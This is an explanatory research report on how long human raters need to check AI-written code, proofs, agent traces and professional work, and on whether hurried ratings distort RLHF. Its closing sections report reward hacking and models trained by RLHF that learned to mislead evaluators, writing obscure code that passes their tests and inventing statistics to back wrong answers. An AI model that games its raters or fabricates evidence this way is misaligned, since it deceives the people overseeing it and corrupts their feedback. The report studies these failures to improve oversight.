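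In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Tasks averaged two hours across the study, so this is roughly 11 minutes per task. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of AI-written code.

A full check would take longer than eleven minutes. The programmers had an average of five years' experience on their projects and had asked for the code themselves, so they already knew what it should do. The researchers counted testing and debugging separately, and another programmer typically reviewed the finished change afterward. A rater seeing the code for the first time would have to fit much more of that work into one time budget.

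The AI tools in that study date from early 2025 and made tasks take 19% longer. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that newer tools probably speed these programmers up, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably. Some programmers now run several AI agents at once, or start an unrelated task while an agent works, and find it hard to say how long any one task took. Anyone who times raters while they wait for an agent to finish will have the same problem.

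METR has also estimated how long AI-written code changes take to repair. Its staff reviewed 15 changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, and found none ready to use. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each change, or an average of 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. METR calls these estimates very rough. They measure repair time, whereas a rater has to find the faults but not fix them.

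| Source | Who did the work | What they did | Time per task | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva and colleagues, on SWE-bench Verified | 93 Python programmers | Screened a task and its tests | 27 minutes for each of 3 people | Outside estimate |
| Oliva and colleagues, own work | 7 researchers | Screened a task and its tests | 20–40 minutes per person | Typical time, reported |
| *SWE-Cycle* | 3 professionals | Checked verdicts on AI agents' work | 1 hour | Average, reported |
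| Becker and colleagues | Experienced programmers | Reviewed and cleaned up AI output during their own work | About 11 minutes | 9% of the average task, from labelled recordings |
| METR, 2025 | METR staff | Estimated repairs to changes that passed tests | 26 minutes | Estimate of repair time |

### Waiting time is not working time

Far more data exist on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that its maintainers can accept ("merge") or turn down. Sites such as GitHub record when someone opens a pull request and when a maintainer merges it, so researchers can calculate the time in between. If a programmer opens one at 4pm on Friday and a maintainer starts reviewing it at 10am on Monday, the time to merge is more than 66 hours, even if the review takes only 20 minutes.

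*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) lists causes of delay including the reviewer's queue, automated tests, the team's availability and the release schedule. It finds that pull requests by AI agents have a longer median time to merge. It suggests that reviewers may inspect AI-written code more cautiously, but they might also just leave it until later.

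Other studies count comments or rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. That suggests extra work, but a round could take one minute or an hour. Averages may also hide differences between individual changes. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged some changes by AI agents instantly, while others went through repeated exchanges and still failed.

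Many AI-written code changes get no review time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in May 2025, 34% of the repositories it sampled were merging all pull requests from agents without review. By February 2026 this had fallen to 13%. All of these repositories already used agents, so the figures don't describe GitHub as a whole.

### If the tests pass, does anyone need to read the code?

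People aren't very good at reviewing code, which strengthens the case for skipping human review. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents now supersede human inspection, cites a study of Microsoft in which reviews did "not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. Reviewers mostly improved style and learned about one another's code. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that about 1% of review comments concern security. If a human reviewer is unlikely to catch a serious fault, an hour of their time is hard to justify, especially when an AI reviewer could do the job.

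There is good evidence that tests alone can't replace human reviewers, though whether AI can is a separate question. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that maintainers would still reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

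Some of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which may not matter for a small personal script. In other cases, the maintainers said the change didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. The AI models had one attempt each and couldn't respond to feedback. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and today's models would probably do better. The maintainers also recorded how long each review took, but METR's report doesn't include the times.

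Tests can accept incomplete code or reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the fault they chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The automated review put this at 4.1%. In the 2024 screening of SWE-bench, 61.1% of tasks had tests that at least one programmer thought might reject a correct solution. One test required a warning with exact wording that the problem report never mentioned.

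Human reviewers also look for problems that ordinary tests would not catch. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a finding that 75% of the defects reviewers catch make code harder to maintain without stopping it from working. Reviewers may miss serious faults partly because they hurry. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes data from Google's Chromium OS project on 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 374 that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect, although the length of a review may include time spent waiting.

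Skimming a small, self-contained function for five minutes probably adds little if the function already has thorough tests. But a rater comparing two chatbot answers often has no tests and has to write some. If one answer then fails a fair test and the other passes, the rater can choose without reading every line. If both pass, the rater still has to judge everything the tests left out.

Better models make the second case more common. If each response passes with probability p, independently of the other, the probabilities are

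exactly one passes: 2p(1 − p); both pass: p².

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If two responses to the same prompt passed or failed independently, both would pass 5% of the time at the lower rate and 64% of the time at the higher rate. At the higher rate, only one would pass in 32% of comparisons, and these are the only comparisons that tests alone could settle. The real share is probably lower, because the two responses tend to succeed or fail together.

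## How long does it take to verify mathematics and multi-step reasoning?

Experts take about 90 minutes to check every step of an AI-written solution to an olympiad problem, and about half an hour to find where an AI agent's work went wrong. Comparing a final answer with a known one takes seconds, much like running tests on code, but it doesn't catch bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

### Right answer, wrong step

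Suppose someone asks a chatbot how often two fair coins should match if they throw the pair 100 times. In this invented example, it answers in three steps:

1. On each throw, the coins either match or don't match.
2. There are two possibilities, so each has a probability of 1/2.
3. The expected number of matches is 100 × 1/2 = 50.

The answer is right, because two of the four equally likely results (both heads or both tails) are matches. But step 2 is wrong, because two possibilities needn't be equally likely. For a pair of dice, the same argument would give 50 matches, but the true figure is about 17.

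A rater who checks only the final answer just has to compare 50 with 50, but one who checks every step has to notice that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 and then decide how to judge step 3. The multiplication in step 3 is correct, but it uses a probability that step 2 failed to establish. The rater can't tell whether step 3 is sound without judging step 2 first, so they have to check the steps in order.

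Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, told graders to mark a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. In their example, a solution states that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. The second step counts as wrong even though its addition is correct.

The rater could also stop at the first error. This takes less work, but people can disagree about which error comes first. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. Step 2 fails LeanPRM's test, but a lenient rater using ProcessBench's test might accept it because its conclusion happens to be true for coins.

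Models reach right answers through bad reasoning often enough to change how they compare. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check the proofs that accompanied models' correct answers to competition questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored similarly on final answers. When the researchers also required a valid proof, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

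### Stopping at the first mistake

Raters first checked reasoning step by step on a large scale for PRM800K, a dataset collected at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). They labelled each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. A reward model trained on these labels to score individual steps picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained only on final answers.

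The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or about 11 labeled steps per solution. Lightman and colleagues don't give a time per step in their account of the method, but each additional ten seconds per step would add about 2,200 hours of rating time.

The researchers collected labels only up to the first incorrect step, partly to limit cost. They reasoned that without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. Raters can stop once they find a mistake and need to read to the end only if they find none.

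A correct solution takes longest to check because the rater has no mistake to stop at. If each step takes ten minutes, a rater who finds a mistake in step 4 of 10 finishes in 40 minutes, while a correct solution of the same length takes 100. Stopping early saves less time as models improve, as it does in fact-checking.

Lightman and colleagues also preferred to show raters solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly. Each contained a mistake, so the rater could stop before the end, but the mistake was probably harder to spot than most because the reward model had rated the solution highly despite it.

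### Ninety minutes for one proof

The best figures for checking difficult mathematics come from Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce. They asked three leading models of 2025 to solve 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Most of the problems were open-ended, so graders had to assess an argument, not just a number. Turing, a data vendor, supplied 52 graders, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

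Pandit and colleagues report that 200 solutions, containing 1,860 steps, took an average of 90 minutes each to grade and another 63 minutes to review. The longest took up to four hours. The first grading alone averaged nearly ten minutes per step.

Each solution went through three rounds of review, so it matters whether the 63 minutes covers one round or all of them. The total suggests all of them:

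200 × (90 + 63) / 60 = 510 hours.

Pandit and colleagues put the whole effort at over 500 hours, compared with the 930 it would have taken if each review round had lasted 63 minutes. The final labels therefore took about two and a half hours of expert time per solution, including roughly 20 minutes for each review.

These graders could consult official solutions, search the internet, run mathematical software and use AI models as assistants. But a model may reach the answer by a different route from the official solution. Whenever a model's solution used a theorem, the grader had to confirm that the theorem's conditions held. If it claimed that a second case "follows by a similar argument", the grader had to check whether it did.

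One of Gemini's mistakes shows why checking a proof takes time. The model proved that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. By the same reasoning, x² and x would be identical because they are equal at x = 1. In a long proof, a grader can miss this mistake by reading the algebra without checking which values of x it covers.

Other graders worked much faster. Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges assess 5,062 AI-written proofs in four weeks. The judges had either competed in the IMO or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, so there were roughly 5,570 judgments.

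The judges' hours aren't known, but the schedule sets a rough upper limit. If all 13 judges had worked 40 hours a week for four weeks, they would have spent 2,080 hours, or about 22 minutes per judgment. The real average was probably lower, because the judges did different amounts of work and full-time weeks seem unlikely.

Differences between the tasks explain part of the gap between 22 and 90 minutes. The judges gave each proof a single verdict of correct or incorrect, with a short justification, so they could stop once they found a serious mistake. They were also more lenient than Pandit and colleagues' graders, accepting any proof that would earn at least five points out of seven. Most problems had about five proofs, so a judge who assessed several proofs of the same problem had to study it only once.

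Dekoninck and colleagues designed the judging process to be fast, reasoning that judges couldn't reasonably spend hours on each problem. After several hundred proofs, they added an AI-written summary that pointed out possible gaps, and the judges said it made them faster and more accurate. Judges could also decline a proof that was too convoluted, which lowers the average judging time, as skipping does on commercial projects.

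The speed doesn't seem to have made the verdicts unreliable. Judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two people graded. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 5%.

It is optimistic to assume that two judges make mistakes independently, because both may miss the same subtle gap. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions wouldn't have prevented.

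### Finding where an agent went wrong

An AI agent takes a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, and leaves a record of them called a trace. Reading a trace is a lot like checking a proof, except that an agent can recover from a mistake, so the first error may be unrelated to the failure.

For example, an agent might have to find a gym that opens before 7am. At step 3 it misspells the street name, and at step 4 it corrects the spelling. At step 6 it reads the opening hours of the wrong branch, and at step 15 it recommends a gym that opens at nine. The first mistake, at step 3, did no harm. The user sees the problem at step 15, but the mistake at step 6 caused it.

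Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error to separate these cases:

decisive step = the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success.

To apply this definition, a rater has to imagine how the rest of the run would have gone after the correction. Sometimes the rater also has to look beyond the trace. If an agent failed to find a fact on a website, the rater has to visit the site to check whether the fact was there. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against simply blaming the last visible error, because that confuses where the failure was noticed with what caused it.

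Three experts on AI agents looked for the decisive error in 184 failed runs. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the job:

(30.9 + 30.2 + 23.2) × 60 / 184 ≈ 27 minutes per run.

The experts first divided the runs between them, then discussed the uncertain cases together and checked one another's work. If the reported hours include those later rounds, the first reading took less than 27 minutes on average. But Zhang and colleagues left out many runs from one complex system because its long traces were too hard to label, and leaving them out would have lowered the average.

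Even with this much time, the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the person. They already knew that every run had failed, whereas a rater looking at a new trace may first have to work out whether anything went wrong.

Finding every error takes longer than finding the decisive one. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces of AI agents' work. Traces of agents answering questions with web searches took an average of 30 minutes each, and traces of agents fixing software took 40.

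Four rounds of verification, at 20 minutes each, brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes per trace. The whole dataset would therefore have taken about 275 hours. These times don't include checking facts outside the trace. If an agent copied a false date from a web page, the raters didn't have to look up the date, and Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would have taken more time.

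The length of a trace is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. Software traces averaged about 33 recorded actions and search traces about eight, so raters spent a little over a minute per action on software traces and more than three and a half minutes per action on search traces. Many actions in a software trace may be routine, such as listing files, whereas a search result has to be read.

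When reviewers rechecked 63 of the traces, they changed the labels on 5–6% of the recorded actions. The researchers take this as a sign of high agreement, but it is weaker evidence than the double grading of proofs. The reviewers were revising existing labels, which they could easily leave unchanged, and about 70% of all actions had no error in the first place.

Agents can also reach the right answer through a flawed process. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling traces step by step, describes a run that ended with a correct answer but included eight wasted rounds of searching and a verification that the agent's own reasoning contradicted. A rater who judged only the answer would have called the run a success. The tool can have an AI model label the steps before a person does, which could save time as long as people don't simply accept its suggestions.

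### Grading a day's work

Some AI outputs are whole pieces of professional work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's models and several competitors on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced their own versions of the work. Other people in the same occupation then compared unlabelled human and AI versions.

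Graders took over an hour on average for each comparison in the 220-task public set. When they saw a task for the first time, they took 109 minutes, according to the software that monitored their work. Later comparisons on the same task were probably quicker because the graders had already read the request and any attached files.

Professionals estimated that doing one of these tasks themselves took 404 minutes, so checking took about 27% as long. The grading time is more reliable because software logged it, while the professionals reported their own working time. Other reviewers validated those reports, but the professionals may still have misjudged how long the tasks took them.

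Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated whether it saves time to try an AI model first and redo the work if the result isn't good enough:

total time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × human's time,

where w is the chance that the model's work beats the human's. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons and took less than five minutes per task, which gives a total of about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for a professional working alone. Nearly all the time spent on a successful attempt is review. If the model's few minutes are ignored, it has to win more than 27% of the time to be worth trying, and the older GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the work slower. Newer models than these would probably save more time.

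Graders agreed 71% of the time, much less often than the judges of mathematical proofs, although the graders probably spent far longer on each item. They were also judging structure, style and appearance, and experienced people can reasonably disagree about these. An extra hour may help a grader find a wrong total in a spreadsheet, but it won't settle which of two layouts looks better.

### When a computer checks the steps

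Software can now take over the step-by-step checking of mathematical proofs. Someone, often an AI model, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. People still have to confirm that the formal theorem means what its author intended.

If a single definition is wrong, proof-checking software can accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem. The Goldbach conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number. Any even number is 1 plus another odd number, so the theorem would be trivial to prove and the software would accept the proof. To catch the error, a person or program would have to compare the formal definition of "prime" with the usual one.

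The software can also reject correct mathematics. In one example in *LeanPRM*, a solution correctly used a fact about dividing xᵐ − yᵐ by x − y. The formal version referred to that fact in a form that the installed library didn't accept, so the check failed. A rater who relied on that result would have marked a correct step as wrong.

In the largest recent example of this kind of review, five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross reviewed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. OpenAI presented the computer-checked proof that a quantum version of the theory exists in four dimensions in October 2026. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 3 the reviewers were checking that the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones.

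*Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the experts checking OpenAI's secret proof hoped to release the Lean proof the following week, and that the 1,147 pages accompanying it would come later. At ten minutes a page, reading those pages would take one person 191 hours, or nearly five working weeks. According to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026), the experts announced on November 9 that they were putting the proof online, though part of it was still missing.

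Checking the theorem's meaning mattered because the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues explained in their November 25 statement that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the proof establishes the announced theorem.

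The review therefore took weeks, but the number of working hours is unknown. Five people working full-time for four weeks would put in 800 hours, and the experts may have spent a tenth of that. They also spent some of the time examining whether OpenAI had properly credited earlier research (they concluded it hadn't) and deciding when to release the material.

### Checking times beside time budgets

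The table shows how much of each check a rater could finish in four of the times commercial raters have reported. Google's Bard raters had deadlines as short as three minutes in 2023, and a Digitive worker described a monitored handling time of five minutes in 2025. Partika usually worked in 30-minute blocks at Outlier, where some projects had a 60-minute expiry limit.

| Check | Time needed | Kind of figure | In 3 minutes | In 5 minutes | In 30 minutes | In 60 minutes |
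|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check two 500-word answers with 20 claims | 64 minutes | Calculated from Niwa and colleagues' measured pace | 5% | 8% | 47% | 94% |
| Read 200 lines of code | 60 minutes | Kemerer and Paulk's recommended maximum speed | 5% | 8% | 50% | All |
| Judge one competition proof as correct or incorrect | Up to 22 minutes | Ceiling derived from Dekoninck and colleagues' schedule, 2025 | At least 13% | At least 22% | All | All |
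| Find the decisive error in a failed agent run | 27 minutes | Derived from Zhang and colleagues' total hours, 2025 | 11% | 18% | All | All |
| Mark every error in a web-search trace, first pass | 30 minutes | Average reported by Deshpande and colleagues, 2025 | 10% | 17% | All | All |
| Mark every error in a software trace, first pass | 40 minutes | Average reported by Deshpande and colleagues, 2025 | 8% | 13% | 75% | All |
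| Grade every step of an olympiad solution, first pass | 90 minutes | Average reported by Pandit and colleagues, 2025 | 3% | 6% | 33% | 67% |
| Compare two pieces of professional work | 109 minutes | Average logged by Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025 | 3% | 5% | 28% | 55% |

The percentages are based on a steady checking pace, but a rater might find a fatal mistake in the first minute or spend 20 minutes on a single line. Most of the rows also cover only one output, so a rater who had to check two proofs before choosing between them could need twice as long.

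The time budgets and the checking times come from different projects, and no one has reported that Google gave its raters five minutes to check an olympiad proof. But since Google changed its Gemini instructions in late 2024, a generalist may have to rate the parts of a proof they understand, even if those parts depend on earlier ones they don't.

Some clients pay for longer checks, as Salesforce did when it hired graders through Turing. But a rater who needed 90 minutes to grade a solution would have earned nothing on Outlier projects with a one-hour expiry limit.

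## Do short budgets make judgments worse, and does that reach the model?

Short budgets make judgments worse, sometimes much worse, when raters need time to find the evidence. Extra time often makes no difference when raters can see what they need at a glance. Whether errors made in haste affect the model depends largely on whether raters make the same mistake or different ones.

### Three minutes for a long passage

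In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge language models' outputs from before and after RLHF.

In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (about 3,750 words), which would take nearly 16 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. In the other task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests for it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

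After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly any more accurate. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task | Time limit | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, reward model built for the task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage, general reward model | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
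| Programming | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators seem to have worked at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and their average time on a program rose from 540 to 558 seconds.

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so we can't tell how many of these errors it caused. The hurried judgments didn't train the models. One reward model learned from judgments made without a time limit, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. The programming reward is closer to hurried rating. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

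The training also had problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

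They reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They still think the underlying risk is plausible, but they think the reported effects are probably much too large. Before RLHF, people given three minutes accepted over 40% of wrong answers, and that finding doesn't depend on the faulty training. A reward model that isn't given the passage is in much the same position as a rater with no time to open the source, although most raters can read at least some of it.

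### Changing the time limit

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wrote the *QuALITY* questions that Wen and colleagues later used, and tested them at two speeds. Some workers had 40 seconds to search the passage and five more seconds to choose among four answers. Others read the whole passage and answered 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes, or about three minutes per question.

On half of the questions in the final dataset, most of the workers under the 45-second limit answered incorrectly. On a sample of the dataset, a majority vote of three people working without that limit was right 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on the questions that most of the time-limited workers got wrong.

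The questions were unusually hard to answer by skimming, because the writers earned bonuses when hurried workers failed and careful readers succeeded. Haste would therefore do less damage on ordinary questions. But the result shows that several people can all get the same question wrong when they haven't had time to read the evidence.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, piloted limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found virtually the same accuracy with each. If anything, accuracy was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. The main experiment had a 90-second limit, and the median worker finished in 54 to 69 seconds, depending on the material provided. Workers who spent longer on average weren't more accurate.

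These two results are compatible. Most of the passages had about 5,000 words, so reading one would take 21 minutes. Someone with either one or two minutes has to search for keywords. Similarly, a vendor that raised the budget for an hour-long check from three minutes to five might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that raters already had enough time.

A short time limit helps with some tasks. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a search query. Time limits improved the quality of their judgments, which was highest at 25 to 30 seconds per document. A deadline may have kept workers focused. People can often judge relevance by skimming, so this is weak evidence about fact-checking.

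None of these experiments gave two groups of raters the same pair of long chatbot answers, with five minutes for one group and an hour for the other. That would be the best test of raters' view that their AETs are too short for accurate work.

### Why slow ratings can look worse

Researchers more often record how long people take and look for a link with accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures and knew which were wrong. Time spent on the task barely correlated with accuracy, and people took an average of 55 seconds whether or not they judged a figure correctly.

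However, when Beck and colleagues accounted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, slower participants were more accurate. They caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules about which emissions to count. Another minute with the table doesn't help much if the rater has misunderstood the rule.

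The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues did somewhat better when they took longer, picking the better document in 71% of comparisons on tasks they completed more slowly than the median and in 65% on faster ones. But the researchers didn't assign these times at random, so the lawyers who took longer may simply have been better judges.

Differences in difficulty can also hide the benefit of extra time. Suppose raters spend one minute on easy comparisons and get 90% right, and spend four minutes on hard ones and get 65% right. In the logs, slow ratings will look less accurate. But if raters who spend only one minute on the hard comparisons get 50% right, the extra three minutes raise accuracy by 15 percentage points. A vendor that set a one-minute limit because of the logs would lose that gain.

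*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) uses response time as a measure of human uncertainty, on the grounds that people deliberate longer over borderline cases. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) looked at items separately and found that workers who took longer gave better judgments on some items and worse ones on others, while on the rest time made no difference. A single correlation across all items would hide these differences.

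### Random mistakes cancel out

There is a good argument that developers needn't worry much about hasty mistakes, because they collect so many judgments. People are inconsistent even about their own preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If we ignore ties, that is what we'd expect from people who have a usual choice but depart from it at random one time in five:

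0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Five raters with the same usual choice and the same rate of slips would reach it by majority vote 94% of the time.

Pooling also works when individual raters are much less reliable. If each of five independent raters is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 60%, this comes to 68%. With 101 raters it is 98%.

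This happened with Yang and colleagues' lawyers. They were right in only 67% of single comparisons, but pooling the comparisons for each task produced rankings whose average correlation with the intended order was 0.908, where 1 is perfect. Pooling also nearly removed the difference between fast and slow work. The correlation was 0.703 for the faster half and 0.720 for the slower half. Both are lower than 0.908 partly because each half contained fewer judgments.

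A developer may therefore do better with several quick judgments than with one careful one. Even if each pair gets only one rating, a reward model can average out random mistakes across many similar pairs.

### Shared mistakes don't

This only works if raters are right more often than wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists ordinary label noise separately from "confidence bias", in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. If a persuasive error leaves each rater only 40% likely to be right, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding raters makes the result worse:

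| Independent raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

An overall accuracy figure can hide a decline on persuasive errors. Suppose one pair in ten contains a persuasive error and the rest are ordinary. Going from five raters to 101 raises overall accuracy from 65% to 88%, while accuracy on the pairs with persuasive errors falls from 32% to 2%.

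People's accuracy does fall below 50% in experiments. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 professionals whether AI answers to reasoning questions were correct. Participants had an estimated 71–81% chance of judging a correct answer correctly, but only a 25–54% chance for a wrong one, depending on its length. The wrong answers had a false conclusion planted after sound reasoning. Too little reading time can't be the main explanation, because the longest answer was 150 words, which takes less than 40 seconds to read, and participants did best on medium-length answers rather than the shortest.

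Length had a similar effect on the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study, who chose the better document only 44% of the time when the worse one was longer. If five lawyers judged independently with that accuracy, their majority would be right 38% of the time. In the original pairs, where the better document was usually longer, individual lawyers were right 70% of the time, and a majority of five would be right 84% of the time.

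Time matters here because it affects how many raters discover the error. Suppose a rater who finishes the check is always right, while one who doesn't is right 30% of the time, close to Friedman and colleagues' estimate for long wrong answers. If a share c of raters finish the check, then

p = c + 0.3(1 − c).

If one rater in seven finishes the check, p is 40%, and if three in seven finish, p is 60%. The majority starts to favour the right answer once about 29% of raters finish, so a small increase in the time budget could reverse the result if it raises the share above that. The increase has no effect if nobody can finish in either budget, as was probably the case in Parrish and colleagues' pilot.

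### From the ratings to the model

Random and shared mistakes also have different effects on a reward model. In the Bradley–Terry model, if 80% of raters choose the correct response, its score is 1.39 higher than the other response's. More random mistakes might reduce the share to 60% and the advantage to 0.41, but training still pushes the language model in the right direction. If shared mistakes reduce the share to 40%, the wrong response scores 0.41 higher, and training rewards the error. More comparisons of the same kind would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

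In OpenAI's GPT-2 project, the model learned its raters' shared preference for copied sentences, but we don't know whether haste caused it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a mismatch between researchers' goals and raters' choices in early work on language models. Researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way comparisons, but with their paid raters on only 38% or 46%, depending on the task. Guessing would give 25%. Random carelessness could explain the lower agreement with raters as well as a shared habit could.

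Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions rather than behaving like random noise. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They attribute such problems to people not having settled opinions about what they're asked, and more time might not fix that.

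Developers can make training less sensitive to bad ratings. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists methods such as label smoothing, which treats a recorded choice as probably right instead of certainly right, and filtering out noisy data. These methods are sensible for random mistakes. But if three raters fall for an invented source and two look it up, a filter based on agreement could remove the only two correct ratings.

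### Does a preference need a full check?

Many comparisons don't need a fact-check. If one response ignores the question, a rater can choose the other in seconds, and an unchecked date in the better response won't change the result. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people were more consistent when they had called a response "much better" rather than "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the clearer preferences.

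Discarding close calls removes a lot of noise, but it may leave in judgments that favor a persuasive wrong answer. A rater who believes an invented statistic can sincerely mark the response containing it as much better.

Ratings are also only one of several signals, as Google has argued. A tired rater can do less harm if a program marks a model's mathematics or runs its code. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), human comparisons weren't part of the reward. As an extra check on the result, three non-experts compared responses from before and after training for 150 prompts. Hasty judgments could have misled the researchers about whether the training had worked, but they couldn't have directly affected the training.

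But other signals only help if they catch the errors that people miss. An AI judge trained on hurried ratings may miss the same errors as the raters. Many developers also still rely heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which depended primarily on human evaluation. Haste is therefore likely to matter most for long, factual or specialised answers that no program can check.

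### Would a rater notice a model gaming its objective?

Models sometimes score well without doing what their developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Some cases are obvious, like the video game boat Wen and colleagues mention, which earned points by going in circles and hitting the same target repeatedly. Anyone watching would notice within seconds, so a one-minute budget would be plenty.

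In their own experiment, the model wrote a tangled program after RLHF whose errors were much harder to catch. It passed every test the evaluators thought of, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet it was easier to reject because it was clearly laid out and often failed the evaluators' first test. In the passage task, the trained model invented economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

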